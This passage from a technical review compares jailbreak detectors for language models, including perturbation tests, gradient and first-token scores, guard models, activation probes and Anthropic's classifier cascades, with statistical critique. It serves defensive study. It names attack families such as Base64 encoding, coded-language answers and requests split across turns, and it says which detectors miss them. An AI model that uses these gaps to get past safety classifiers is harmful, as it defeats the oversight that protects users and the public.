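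Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make a model less safe, citing the rise in Phi-4's attack success rate from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. The evidence is weaker than it looks. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model comply with one it would otherwise refuse, yet the success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 under Erase-and-Check and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 under the perplexity filter. Those increases must come from random variation in the answers, the automatic judge or some other difference between runs, and the same causes could account for much of the change on Phi-4. The $p$-value for Phi-4 is about 0.03 before correcting for the study's 30 comparisons.

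The sixth defence monitors four-turn conversations in which the attacker splits the request into harmless-looking parts. It flagged 12.1% of the conversations in which the attack succeeded and 15.1% of those in which the attack failed. The audit does not include a false-positive rate for ordinary conversations.

### Newer tests of fragility

SmoothLLM counts refusals, so it can miss a refusal in unfamiliar wording. *JailGuard*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (March 2025), compares the answers instead. It makes four to eight variants of an input, collects the model's answer to each, and flags the input if the answers differ by more than a threshold. The assumption is that small changes to an attack turn some of the answers into refusals, whereas answers to a harmless question stay much the same.

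JailGuard includes 18 ways of altering text and images, and its default version combines three of them. Its test set contained 11,000 items, including 15 types of attack, some of which hijack a model's task instead of asking for something forbidden. On text, JailGuard classified 86.14% of the items correctly. It was right more than 70% of the time for ten types of text attack. For benign inputs it was right more than 80% of the time, so its false-positive rate could be nearly 20%, which would be far too high for a chat assistant.

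Comparing answers has another weakness, which Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025), in *NegBLEURT Forest*, set out in their analysis. If an attack works on every variant, all the answers are harmful and therefore alike. They measured consistency among $n = 10$ answers $R_1, \dots, R_n$ as

$$\mu_{\max} = \max_{i} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S(R_i, R_j),$$

where $S$ is the similarity of two answers. A low value means that even the most typical answer differs from the rest. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine between text embeddings, didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones, because embeddings can miss the difference between "I can" and "I cannot". NegBLEURT, a similarity model sensitive to negation, separated them better, but the two groups still overlapped.

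Sleem and colleagues therefore built a detector that compares a single answer with about 50 typical refusals. It extracts the sentence that most resembles a refusal or an apology, computes its similarity to the examples, and uses an isolation forest to look for outliers. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as an outlier if only a few splits are needed to isolate it.

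The method has an implicit threshold, although the paper describes it as threshold-free. The algorithm is set to find exactly one outlier. If a new refusal were interchangeable with the 50 example refusals, it would be the outlier once in 51 times, a false-positive rate of 2%. On Llama 2, the detector found every successful attack among 161 harmful prompts, with an accuracy of 89.4%. These figures imply that it also labeled about 20% of the failed attacks as successful, so real refusals evidently differ from the examples.

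The detector's null hypothesis is that a harmful prompt has *failed*. An ordinary answer to a harmless question, like the response to a successful attack, doesn't resemble a refusal, so the detector would probably flag it. The detector could help researchers judge the results of attacks, but it can't screen ordinary traffic by itself.

The most successful of these methods is the embedding disruption of Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Lin and colleagues argue that attackers need many attempts to find a jailbreak that works, so working jailbreaks must be isolated points surrounded by failures. A small push should therefore bring back the refusal. With $e$ for the embeddings of the prompt and $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_B$ for the changes tried, the score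 is

$$s(x) = \max_{1 \leq b \leq B} R\big(M(e + \delta_b)\big),$$

where $R$ is 1 if the model's answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise. A single refusal is enough to flag the prompt.

The team first tried thousands of changes per prompt. Altering the last token worked best, and altering one number in its embedding worked as well as altering twenty. As the noise grew stronger, refusals alternated with unaffected answers, and very strong noise produced gibberish. But the successful changes mostly moved the token towards one of a few "anchor" tokens, which differ between model families. The final method tries steps towards these anchors first, then random strengths until it reaches its limit on attempts.

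On three open models, the method caught 99% to 100% of GCG prompts and 87% to 100% of PAIR prompts, with false-positive rates of 0% to 2%. It caught only 52% to 68% of prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that learns its own strategies. When the changes were transferred as text to models whose internals are hidden, the method caught 56% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts on GPT-4.1 and 76% on Gemini 2.5.

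The low false-positive rate is surprising because each attempt gives a harmless prompt another chance to trigger a refusal. If the attempts were independent, keeping the false-positive rate below 1% over 50 attempts would require a refusal rate below about 1 in 5,000 per attempt. Lin and colleagues report that even exhaustive searches found no refusal for benign prompts. But they measured false alarms on AlpacaEval and IFEval, which contain mostly plain instructions. A harmless question about poisons starts much closer to a refusal, so a small push may well produce one.

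### How close the model is to refusing

Two methods from 2024 use gradients to look for a suppressed refusal. Xiaomeng Hu, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho designed Gradient Cuff as a test in two steps. The first step samples several answers and flags the prompt if more than half are refusals. For the remaining prompts, the second step shifts the embeddings slightly in random directions and samples more answers. If $r(e)$ is the share of refusals, a shift of size $\mu$ in direction $u$ gives a slope of

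$$\frac{r(e + \mu u) - r(e)}{\mu}.$$

Gradient Cuff combines several such slopes and flags the prompt if the result is steep. Like embedding disruption, it therefore assumes that a small change can make a jailbroken model refuse again.

The slope is hard to measure. If the true refusal rate is 10%, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of more than 9 percentage points, and dividing by a small $\mu$ magnifies the error. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gradient Cuff on Llama 3 against six attack families. Gradient Cuff caught 92% of the attacks on average, but the rate for individual families had a standard deviation of up to 6.7 points between runs. It also had a high false-positive rate on several sets of benign prompts.

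GradSafe, by Yueqi Xie and colleagues, needs no sampling. It pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and computes the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. The score is the similarity between this gradient and those of known unsafe prompts. GradSafe assumes that making the model comply with any unsafe prompt would change the same safety-related parameters.

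This holds only for some attacks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.94 for one group of handwritten attacks on the smaller Llama 2 model, but between 0.71 and 0.87 for Cipher across six models. On Llama 3, Zhang and colleagues found that GradSafe caught 95% of AutoDAN prompts, 22% of GCG prompts and under 1% of ActorAttack prompts, which spread a request over several turns. It detected 37% of attacks on average, compared with 6% for perplexity. Perplexity should work best on GCG, but it caught only 38% of those prompts.

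### The first words of the answer

A detector can use the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer with almost no extra computation. For a harmless question, one or two tokens usually have nearly all the probability. Candogan and colleagues found that attacks spread the probability over more tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because refusal training keeps a refusal fairly likely even when the attack succeeds.

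Single-Pass Detection, the method of Candogan and colleagues, records the negative logarithms of the 50 highest token probabilities at each of the first five positions in the model's answer. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, uses these 250 numbers to separate attacks from benign prompts. For Llama 2, the team trained the classifier on 200 attacks and 400 benign prompts. OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, so for GPT-4 the team used 25 positions instead of five. On GPT-4, the method caught 85% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 9.5%, though the test included only 40 attacks.

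Free Jailbreak Detection, from Chen and colleagues, uses only the probability of the likeliest first token. It puts a short encouraging instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the prompt $x$. With $z_v$ for the raw score (logit) that the model then gives token $v$, the confidence is

$$c(x) = \max_v \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}},$$

and the method flags prompts with *low* confidence. $T$ is the temperature, a number that evens out the probabilities when it is greater than 1.

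The temperature can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. In an example from the paper, the logits are 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt and 10, 8 and 8 for another. At $T = 1$, the confidence is 0.73 for the first and 0.79 for the second. At $T = 2$, the order reverses, to 0.62 and 0.58, because the second prompt has two strong alternatives. Chen and colleagues choose the temperature on training data that includes attacks, so the method requires more training than it seems to.

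The instruction matters more than the temperature. Adding it raised the AUROC for AutoDAN on the larger Vicuna model from 0.05 to 0.94. An AUROC of 0.05 means the model was almost always more confident on attacks than on benign prompts. Chen and colleagues explain that the instruction makes the model more confident in its answers to benign prompts but has less effect on attacks, which draw most of the model's attention. Confidence on its own is therefore an unreliable sign of a jailbreak.

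SelfGrader, published in April 2026, has the model grade the prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100, but uses the probabilities of all the grades instead of the grade the model would print. If $p_v$ is the probability of grade $v$, the expected grade is $s^{+} = \sum_v v\,p_v$. A second set of instructions asks for a grade of harmlessness, which gives $s^{-}$. The final score is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - s^{-}),$$

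and by default the method flags prompts that score above 50. A prompt with a harmfulness of 70 and a harmlessness of 40 would score 65. Before computing the averages, SelfGrader drops the least likely 80% of the grades.

Unlike the other scores, this one depends on the model's judgement of what the prompt is for. It also depends heavily on graded examples in the instructions. Without them, the method missed 70% of attacks instead of 2.5%. Removing the harmlessness grade raised the false-positive rate from 1.9% to 29%. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the harmfulness grade can be from an ideal grade, given enough examples. But that limit includes 100 times the model's own grading error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

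| Method and protected model | Attacks | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Pass Detection, Llama 2 | GCG; AutoDAN | 99.8%; 100% | 0.25% (AlpacaEval); 0% (QNLI) |
| Single-Pass Detection, Vicuna | GCG; AutoDAN; PAIR; PAP | 99%; 96%; 79%; 84% | 12.5% (AlpacaEval); 11.7% (QNLI) |
| Free Jailbreak Detection, Llama 2 | AutoDAN | 93% | 13% |
| Free Jailbreak Detection, Vicuna (smaller version) | AutoDAN | 68% | 23% |
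| SelfGrader, Llama 3 | Six families | 97.5% | 1.9% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models, attacks and benign prompts differ. SelfGrader has the strongest result, because its benign prompts included some that only sound harmful, and it used the same examples and threshold for all the attacks. It did worst on MultiJail, which translates requests into other languages, missing 11.7% of those attacks. Single-Pass Detection scored almost perfectly on Llama 2, but its classifier had trained on the same two attack families used in the test, and on Vicuna it flagged about one in eight harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend fixing a low false-positive rate and then reporting detection for each attack family, but few of these studies do so.

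Other detectors use earlier stages of the computation that produces the first probabilities. They include activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal states, and related detectors such as MTK.

### What each score costs

Processing a prompt is much faster than writing an answer, because the model handles all the prompt's tokens together but produces an answer one token at a time. Detection time therefore depends mostly on the number of extra answers the model has to write. The times below are in seconds per prompt, measured by Candogan and colleagues on Llama 2 and by Zhang and colleagues on Llama 3. They are comparable only within a column.

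| Score | Extra work for each prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | One pass over the prompt | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| SmoothLLM | Ten answers | 19.7 | |
| JailGuard | Four to eight answers | | |
| NegBLEURT Forest | Analysis of the finished answer | | |
| Embedding disruption | Up to the full budget of attempts, such as 50 | | |
| Gradient Cuff | Many sampled answers | | 39.8 |
| GradSafe | One pass forward and one backward | | 3.2 |
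| Single-Pass Detection | Almost none | 0.23 | |
| Free Jailbreak Detection | Almost none | | |
| SelfGrader | Two grading passes | | 0.77 |

Llama 3 took 0.86 seconds to answer a prompt in the same tests, so running SelfGrader first nearly doubles the wait. Free Jailbreak Detection adds less delay. Chen and colleagues measured 396 seconds for a batch of benign prompts with it and 394 without it. On the same batch, SmoothLLM took 1,568 seconds and GradSafe took 405. GradSafe's overhead was far smaller here than in the Llama 3 tests, so its relative overhead seems to depend a good deal on the set-up and the length of the answers. GradSafe also needed about 50 gigabytes of extra memory on Llama 3, compared with 0.6 for SelfGrader.

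Embedding disruption probably takes more computation in use than you would expect from its published search times. Lin and colleagues report that the search needed between 3 and 18 attempts on average, depending on the model, to reach its final detection rate. But the search stops early only when it finds a refusal, which it should never find for a benign prompt, so nearly all ordinary traffic would use the maximum number of attempts.

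## How do trained classifiers and activation probes detect attacks?

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which features separate attacks from benign prompts, whereas perplexity, fragility and first-token confidence are properties that researchers picked in advance. Guard models learn from the text of the prompt, and activation probes learn from the internal states of the model they protect.

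### From a label to a score

Before a guard model prints a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a logit for every possible next token. With $z_u$ and $z_s$ for the logits of "unsafe" and "safe", and ignoring all other tokens, the probability of "unsafe" is

$$s(x) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}} = \sigma(z_u - z_s),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Logits of 3 and 1 give a score of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. A guard model that just prints the likelier label has an implicit threshold of 0.5. An operator who can read the probabilities can choose a different one.

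Developers train the model with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Suppose that a share $q$ of the training prompts that look like $x$ are attacks. If the model gives them all the score $s$, its average loss on them is

$$-q \log s - (1-q)\log(1-s),$$

which is smallest at $s = q$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score therefore approaches the share of attacks among similar training prompts.

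### What the log-odds measure

Let $\pi$ be the share of attacks in the whole training set. By Bayes' rule, the share of attacks among prompts like $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{\pi\, p_1(x)}{\pi\, p_1(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_0(x)}.$$

Dividing by $1 - s(x)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)} = \log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The left side is the classifier's log-odds, which for a guard model is $z_u - z_s$. The first term on the right is the logarithm of Neyman and Pearson's likelihood ratio, and the second is a constant set by the ratio of attacks to benign prompts in the training data. The constant shifts every prompt's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ROC curve. An ideally trained classifier therefore computes the best possible score, even though nobody can write down either distribution.

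The constant changes what the default threshold of 0.5 means, so two developers who both keep it can be running quite different tests. About 51% of the prompts in WildJailbreak are harmful, so an ideal classifier trained on that dataset would flag prompts with a likelihood ratio above roughly 1. If only one training prompt in ten were an attack, the same threshold would require a ratio above 9.

Live traffic has its own share of attacks, $\rho$. To turn the score into a probability for that traffic, the operator replaces the old constant with a new one:

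$$\text{log-odds in traffic} = \log\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts gives a prompt a score of 0.99, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the odds are 99 to 9,999, so the prompt has about a 1% chance of being an attack. Anyone who reads the score as a probability needs to correct for the base rate in this way, but an operator who only compares scores to a threshold doesn't.

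The correction works only if nothing but the share of attacks has changed. If the benign prompts in live traffic differ from those in the training set, the classifier has learned the wrong $p_0$, which a constant can't correct. The false-positive rate helps distinguish these cases because, at a fixed threshold, it depends only on the benign prompts and not on the share of attacks.

### How current guard models compare

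In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared their system with three widely used guard models: Meta's PromptGuard and Llama Guard 4, and OpenAI's Moderation classifier, which is available through its API. The figures below are the shares of attacks detected when the protected model was Vicuna. An attack counts as detected if the guard flags the prompt or the response, except for PromptGuard, which reads only prompts. AIM is a fixed role-play template, and Base64 is a standard way of encoding text.

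| Guard | AIM | Base64 | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 0% | 100% | 60.0% | 33.1% | 43.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 55.2% | 0% | 50.6% | 46.3% | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 49.0% | 100% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 61.9% | 54.0% |
| GuardrailAgent | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 80.6% | 76.9% | 87.5% |

PromptGuard appears to test a prompt's form. It catches every prompt built on a familiar template and misses every prompt in Base64. Islam and colleagues tested a later version on AEGIS2.0, a dataset with many undisguised harmful requests. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, was 8.5 out of 100, compared with 77.3 for Llama Guard 3.

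GuardrailAgent searches a regularly updated collection of known attacks and has a general-purpose language model compare the prompt with them. Its lead is probably smaller on unpublished attacks, because Chang and colleagues filled the collection from widely used jailbreak datasets and tested on public benchmarks. The 1,000 benign prompts were also easy to classify. ChatGPT wrote them all to be safe and legal, and the published F1 scores imply that Llama Guard 4 flagged fewer than 1% of them. Llama Guard 4's default threshold may simply be too high for this mixture of attacks.

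### A guard model that argues both sides

ARBITER, the guard model from Islam and colleagues, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Before labeling a prompt, it generates an argument for a harmless reading and one for a harmful reading, each up to 24 tokens long, and then a comparison of up to 40 tokens. It then outputs which reading won, the label and the words in the prompt that make it unsafe.

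The untuned model generated the training examples, which removed the need for a larger teacher model. Ordinary training on these examples worked poorly because the usual loss averages over all tokens, so the single token with the safety label had only about 1% of the influence or less. Islam and colleagues instead averaged the loss separately within each part of the output and gave the label ten times the weight of the reasoning.

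Their comparisons suggest that this change in the loss matters more than the two-sided reasoning. Models that argued both sides had lower F1 scores than models with no reasoning in eight of nine comparisons when trained with the ordinary loss, but higher scores in eight of nine when trained with the new loss. Islam and colleagues didn't train a no-reasoning model with the new loss, so it's unclear how much reasoning itself helps. When both used the new loss, two-sided reasoning beat ordinary reasoning in seven of nine comparisons, mostly by small margins.

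On WildJailbreak, ARBITER detected 96.15% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 7.62%. AprielGuard, another recent guard model, detected 96% at a false-positive rate of 31%. Islam and colleagues trained a separate version of ARBITER on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the detection rate.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
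|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 13.5%; 86.0% | 12.3%; 84.5% | 3.0%; 77.9% |
| WildGuardMix | 38.5%; 92.2% | 6.2%; 86.3% | 5.2%; 87.9% |
| ToxicChat | 12.6%; 73.9% | 6.7%; 63.7% | 2.3%; 90.3% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix has a false-positive rate of 6.2% on WildGuardMix's test set and 38.5% on AEGIS2.0. Either the benign prompts in AEGIS2.0 are different, or its annotators called some prompts benign that WildGuardMix's annotators would have called harmful, and probably both are true. A different share of attacks can't explain the gap, because the false-positive rate is calculated only from benign prompts.

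ARBITER takes 0.66 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor, about ten times as long as a version without reasoning. Its final label also doesn't always follow from its written reasoning. Two annotators read 200 examples, and in about 15% of them the label didn't match the conclusion of the written comparison. The model computes the label's probability after writing its reasoning, so the score depends on the specific text it wrote as well as on the prompt.

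### Activation probes

A probe avoids running a second language model. As the protected model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, $h$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid function:

$$s(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

A linear probe's log-odds are $w^\top h + b$, so it can match the ideal classifier only if the log likelihood ratio is a linear function of the activations. The ratio is linear when both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. In the worked example with bell curves centred at 0 and 2, the log likelihood ratio is $2s - 2$. A probe trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts would learn a weight of 2 and a constant of −2. If one training prompt in ten were an attack, the weight would stay the same and the constant would fall to about −4.2.

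Probes take very little computation to run. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, probing every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, use slightly more flexible probes. For each layer they train a small network on the activations at the prompt's last token,

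$$s_\ell(h) = \sigma\!\left(w_2^\top \max(0,\, W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\right),$$

where $W_1$, $w_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned. They keep a few layers whose probes give different information and combine the outputs in their detector, Sentinel, which has under 5 million parameters and takes about 50 milliseconds. Some probes classified prompts with up to 99% accuracy, including prompts that the model went on to answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that many jailbreaks succeed even though the middle layers contain clear signs of harm, because later layers don't act on them.

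That conclusion needs some caution because a probe could separate the training pairs by topic alone. The data contrasts forbidden requests with ordinary instructions, and one illustrated pair sets a question about making illegal drugs against one about grilling salmon. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature the probe can read may not affect the model's answer.

### Refusal directions and nearest examples

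HiddenDetect, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, looks for signs of refusal in the activations. In its simplest form, such a detector chooses a direction $v$ associated with refusing and measures how closely the activations align with it:

$$s(h) = \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Liu and colleagues point out that scoring prompts along a fixed refusal direction can miss attacks that leave other signs of harm in place but override them later in the computation. An attack that pushes the activations away from refusal may also score lower than an ordinary question. This could explain why the suffix attacks on Llama-3 scored below benign prompts about nine times in ten. A probe trained on such attacks could learn to flag unusually low scores, but a fixed refusal direction can't.

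MTK, the detector whose scores bunched just below the threshold on Llama-2, compares the prompt with stored examples instead. It ranks benign and malicious examples by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and the score depends on which kind comes nearest. A basic nearest-neighbour estimate shows how this relates to the likelihood ratio. If $k_1$ of the $n_1$ malicious examples and $k_0$ of the $n_0$ benign ones are among the nearest neighbours, then

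$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} \approx \frac{k_1/n_1}{k_0/n_0}.$$

If a detector stores 500 malicious and 1,000 benign examples, and 15 of a prompt's 20 nearest neighbours are malicious, the prompt's estimated likelihood ratio is 6. An operator can add new attacks to the detector without retraining it, but its scores are sensitive to which examples the operator stores.

### Training a classifier from written rules

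All these classifiers need labelled data, and there are few real examples of the most dangerous requests. For the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues generated the data from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is meant to prevent unnecessary refusals.

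A language model without refusal training wrote questions for each category, then harmless and harmful answers. The team translated and reworded these texts, combined them with known jailbreak techniques and used a model to generate more attacks. They also added ordinary questions and answers from contractors. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new data, which is much quicker than waiting for people to misuse the model.

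The output classifier has to judge an unfinished answer. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a label $y$ for the complete answer, training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_1,\dots,t_j)\big).$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves the classifier's ability to model language, and the second is the cross-entropy at every token. By the same argument as for prompts, the ideal score at token $j$ is the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far.

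A single high token score stops the answer, so the score for the whole answer is effectively its highest token score, and longer answers have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a 1,000-token answer would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Scores at neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, so the real increase is smaller.

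Sharma and colleagues offered up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a domain. The 405 people they invited spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But these people were attacking a prototype that refused far more harmless requests than the later version. The team measured the 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals and the 95% of attempts refused on the later version, using automated tests instead of human attackers.

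### Judging the answer together with the prompt

For the next version, a largely overlapping team at Anthropic looked for weaknesses in the old one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless material, which hid it from the input classifier. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which the output classifier couldn't interpret without the prompt. (These tricks often make the model's answers worse.)

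Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. With $r$ for the response, the log likelihood ratio of the whole exchange is

$$\log\frac{p_1(x,r)}{p_0(x,r)} = \log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} + \log\frac{p_1(r \mid x)}{p_0(r \mid x)}.$$

A classifier that reads only the response can't compute the last term, because the same answer about cooking ingredients may be harmless after one prompt and dangerous after another that gives each ingredient a second meaning. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair because a larger model had to read every token of the answer.

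### Smoothing over tokens

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a linear probe that reads all the layers of the protected model as it writes. A single odd token can produce a very high score, so they average the logits over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w^\top h_{t-k} + b\right).$$

At a threshold of 0, the probe raises no alarm if one token has a logit of 12 and the other 15 have −4, because the average is −3. It would raise an alarm if all 16 tokens had a logit of 3. When the probe is in use, the team instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

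Cunningham and colleagues also changed the training loss. Many harmful answers begin with a harmless introduction. If two exchanges start with the same words but only one turns harmful, the ordinary loss pushes the score for those words towards 50%. They therefore weighted the loss at each token in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. A token with a smoothed logit of −4 then has about 0.25% of the weight of one with a logit of 2, so scoring a harmful answer's introduction as harmless adds little to the loss. A confident mistake anywhere in a harmless answer still gets a heavy penalty.

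The 50% was the correct probability for those opening words. The weighted loss makes the probe better at deciding when to stop an answer, but its output no longer estimates the chance that the answer will be harmful, so the threshold has to come from measured error rates.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, using a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

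### How a cascade saves work

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the first finds suspicious. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* likens this to passing a request up to a manager. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

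In the team's first cascade, the first stage needed about a third as much compute as the second on the same traffic, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the compute of running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that total. Replacing the first stage with a probe removed nearly all of the first stage's compute. In the final system, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute is a little over 5.5% of that needed to run the second stage on everything.

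If an alarm requires both stages to flag the exchange, the error rates multiply. With $A$ for escalation and $B$ for a flag at the second stage,

$$\text{false-positive rate} = P_0(A)\,P_0(B \mid A), \qquad \text{detection rate} = P_1(A)\,P_1(B \mid A).$$

If the first stage escalates 99% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. It can never catch more attacks than the first stage escalates, so the first threshold should be low.

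The cascade's false-positive rate depends on whether its stages wrongly flag the same benign exchanges. If the first stage escalated 5.5% of benign exchanges and the second independently flagged 0.1% of all benign exchanges, the cascade would flag 0.0055%. The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, about nine times as much. The comparison is rough, because those flags include real attacks and the 0.1% is only a plausible figure for the second stage. We should still expect the stages to share mistakes, because almost any classifier will give a harmless question about nerve agents a high score.

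The final system also uses the probe's score in the second decision. For escalated exchanges, it computes

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Averaging detectors' scores helps most when their errors are unrelated, because the errors partly cancel. If two detectors each have attack scores two standard deviations above benign scores, as in the worked example, and their errors have correlation $r$, averaging their scores increases the gap to $2\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$ standard deviations.

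| Correlation of errors | Gap after averaging | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 49% |
| 0 | 2.83 | 69% |

A second detector helps only if it makes different errors from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This is probably because the probe reads activations while both classifiers read text. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair they tried. They chose the weights on the same attacks they used for testing, which makes the result look better than it should, although equal weights did almost as well. They measured the correlations only on attacks, but correlation on benign exchanges matters just as much because it affects false alarms.

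### Do the 2026 classifiers work better?

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

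| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Share of production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

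The reduction in compute is large and convincing. The improvement in robustness is much less certain because it rests on very few vulnerabilities. With one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, a 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all the other systems. This interval also assumes that queries are independent, although attackers build on their earlier attempts. The team also replaced half the questions and raised the rewards between campaigns.

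Most of the reported drop in refusals came from something other than the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Its 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic without blocking anything. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably real attacks, so the false-positive rate may be lower.

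Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade or the final system. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find some for the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is therefore stronger evidence about what the participants could do in that time than about what a well-equipped expert could do to the final system.

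Classifiers also fail when the software around them fails. During the 2025 test, a bug let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparent universal jailbreak depended on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. Detection and false-positive rates cover only the traffic that the detector checks.

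### Asking the model to assess the conversation

Anthropic's self-assessment method, from October 2026, uses the protected model itself as the classifier. After each response, Zhang and colleagues ask Claude to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether it refused, with a one-sentence reason.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), gives further details of the method. It adds less than 2% to the computation required. Training began with assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels. When the developers left out all training examples of fraud, the method still found more than 80% of fraud cases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest of four models found about 16% of harmful conversations and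 the largest about 96%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment detected 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled harmful (94% of the high-priority ones), but that classifier makes mistakes too. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, the classifier correctly identifies 800, and self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. Self-assessment might flag none of the other 200 or all of them, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Any of those 200 that it flags would count as false positives, even though they are harmful.

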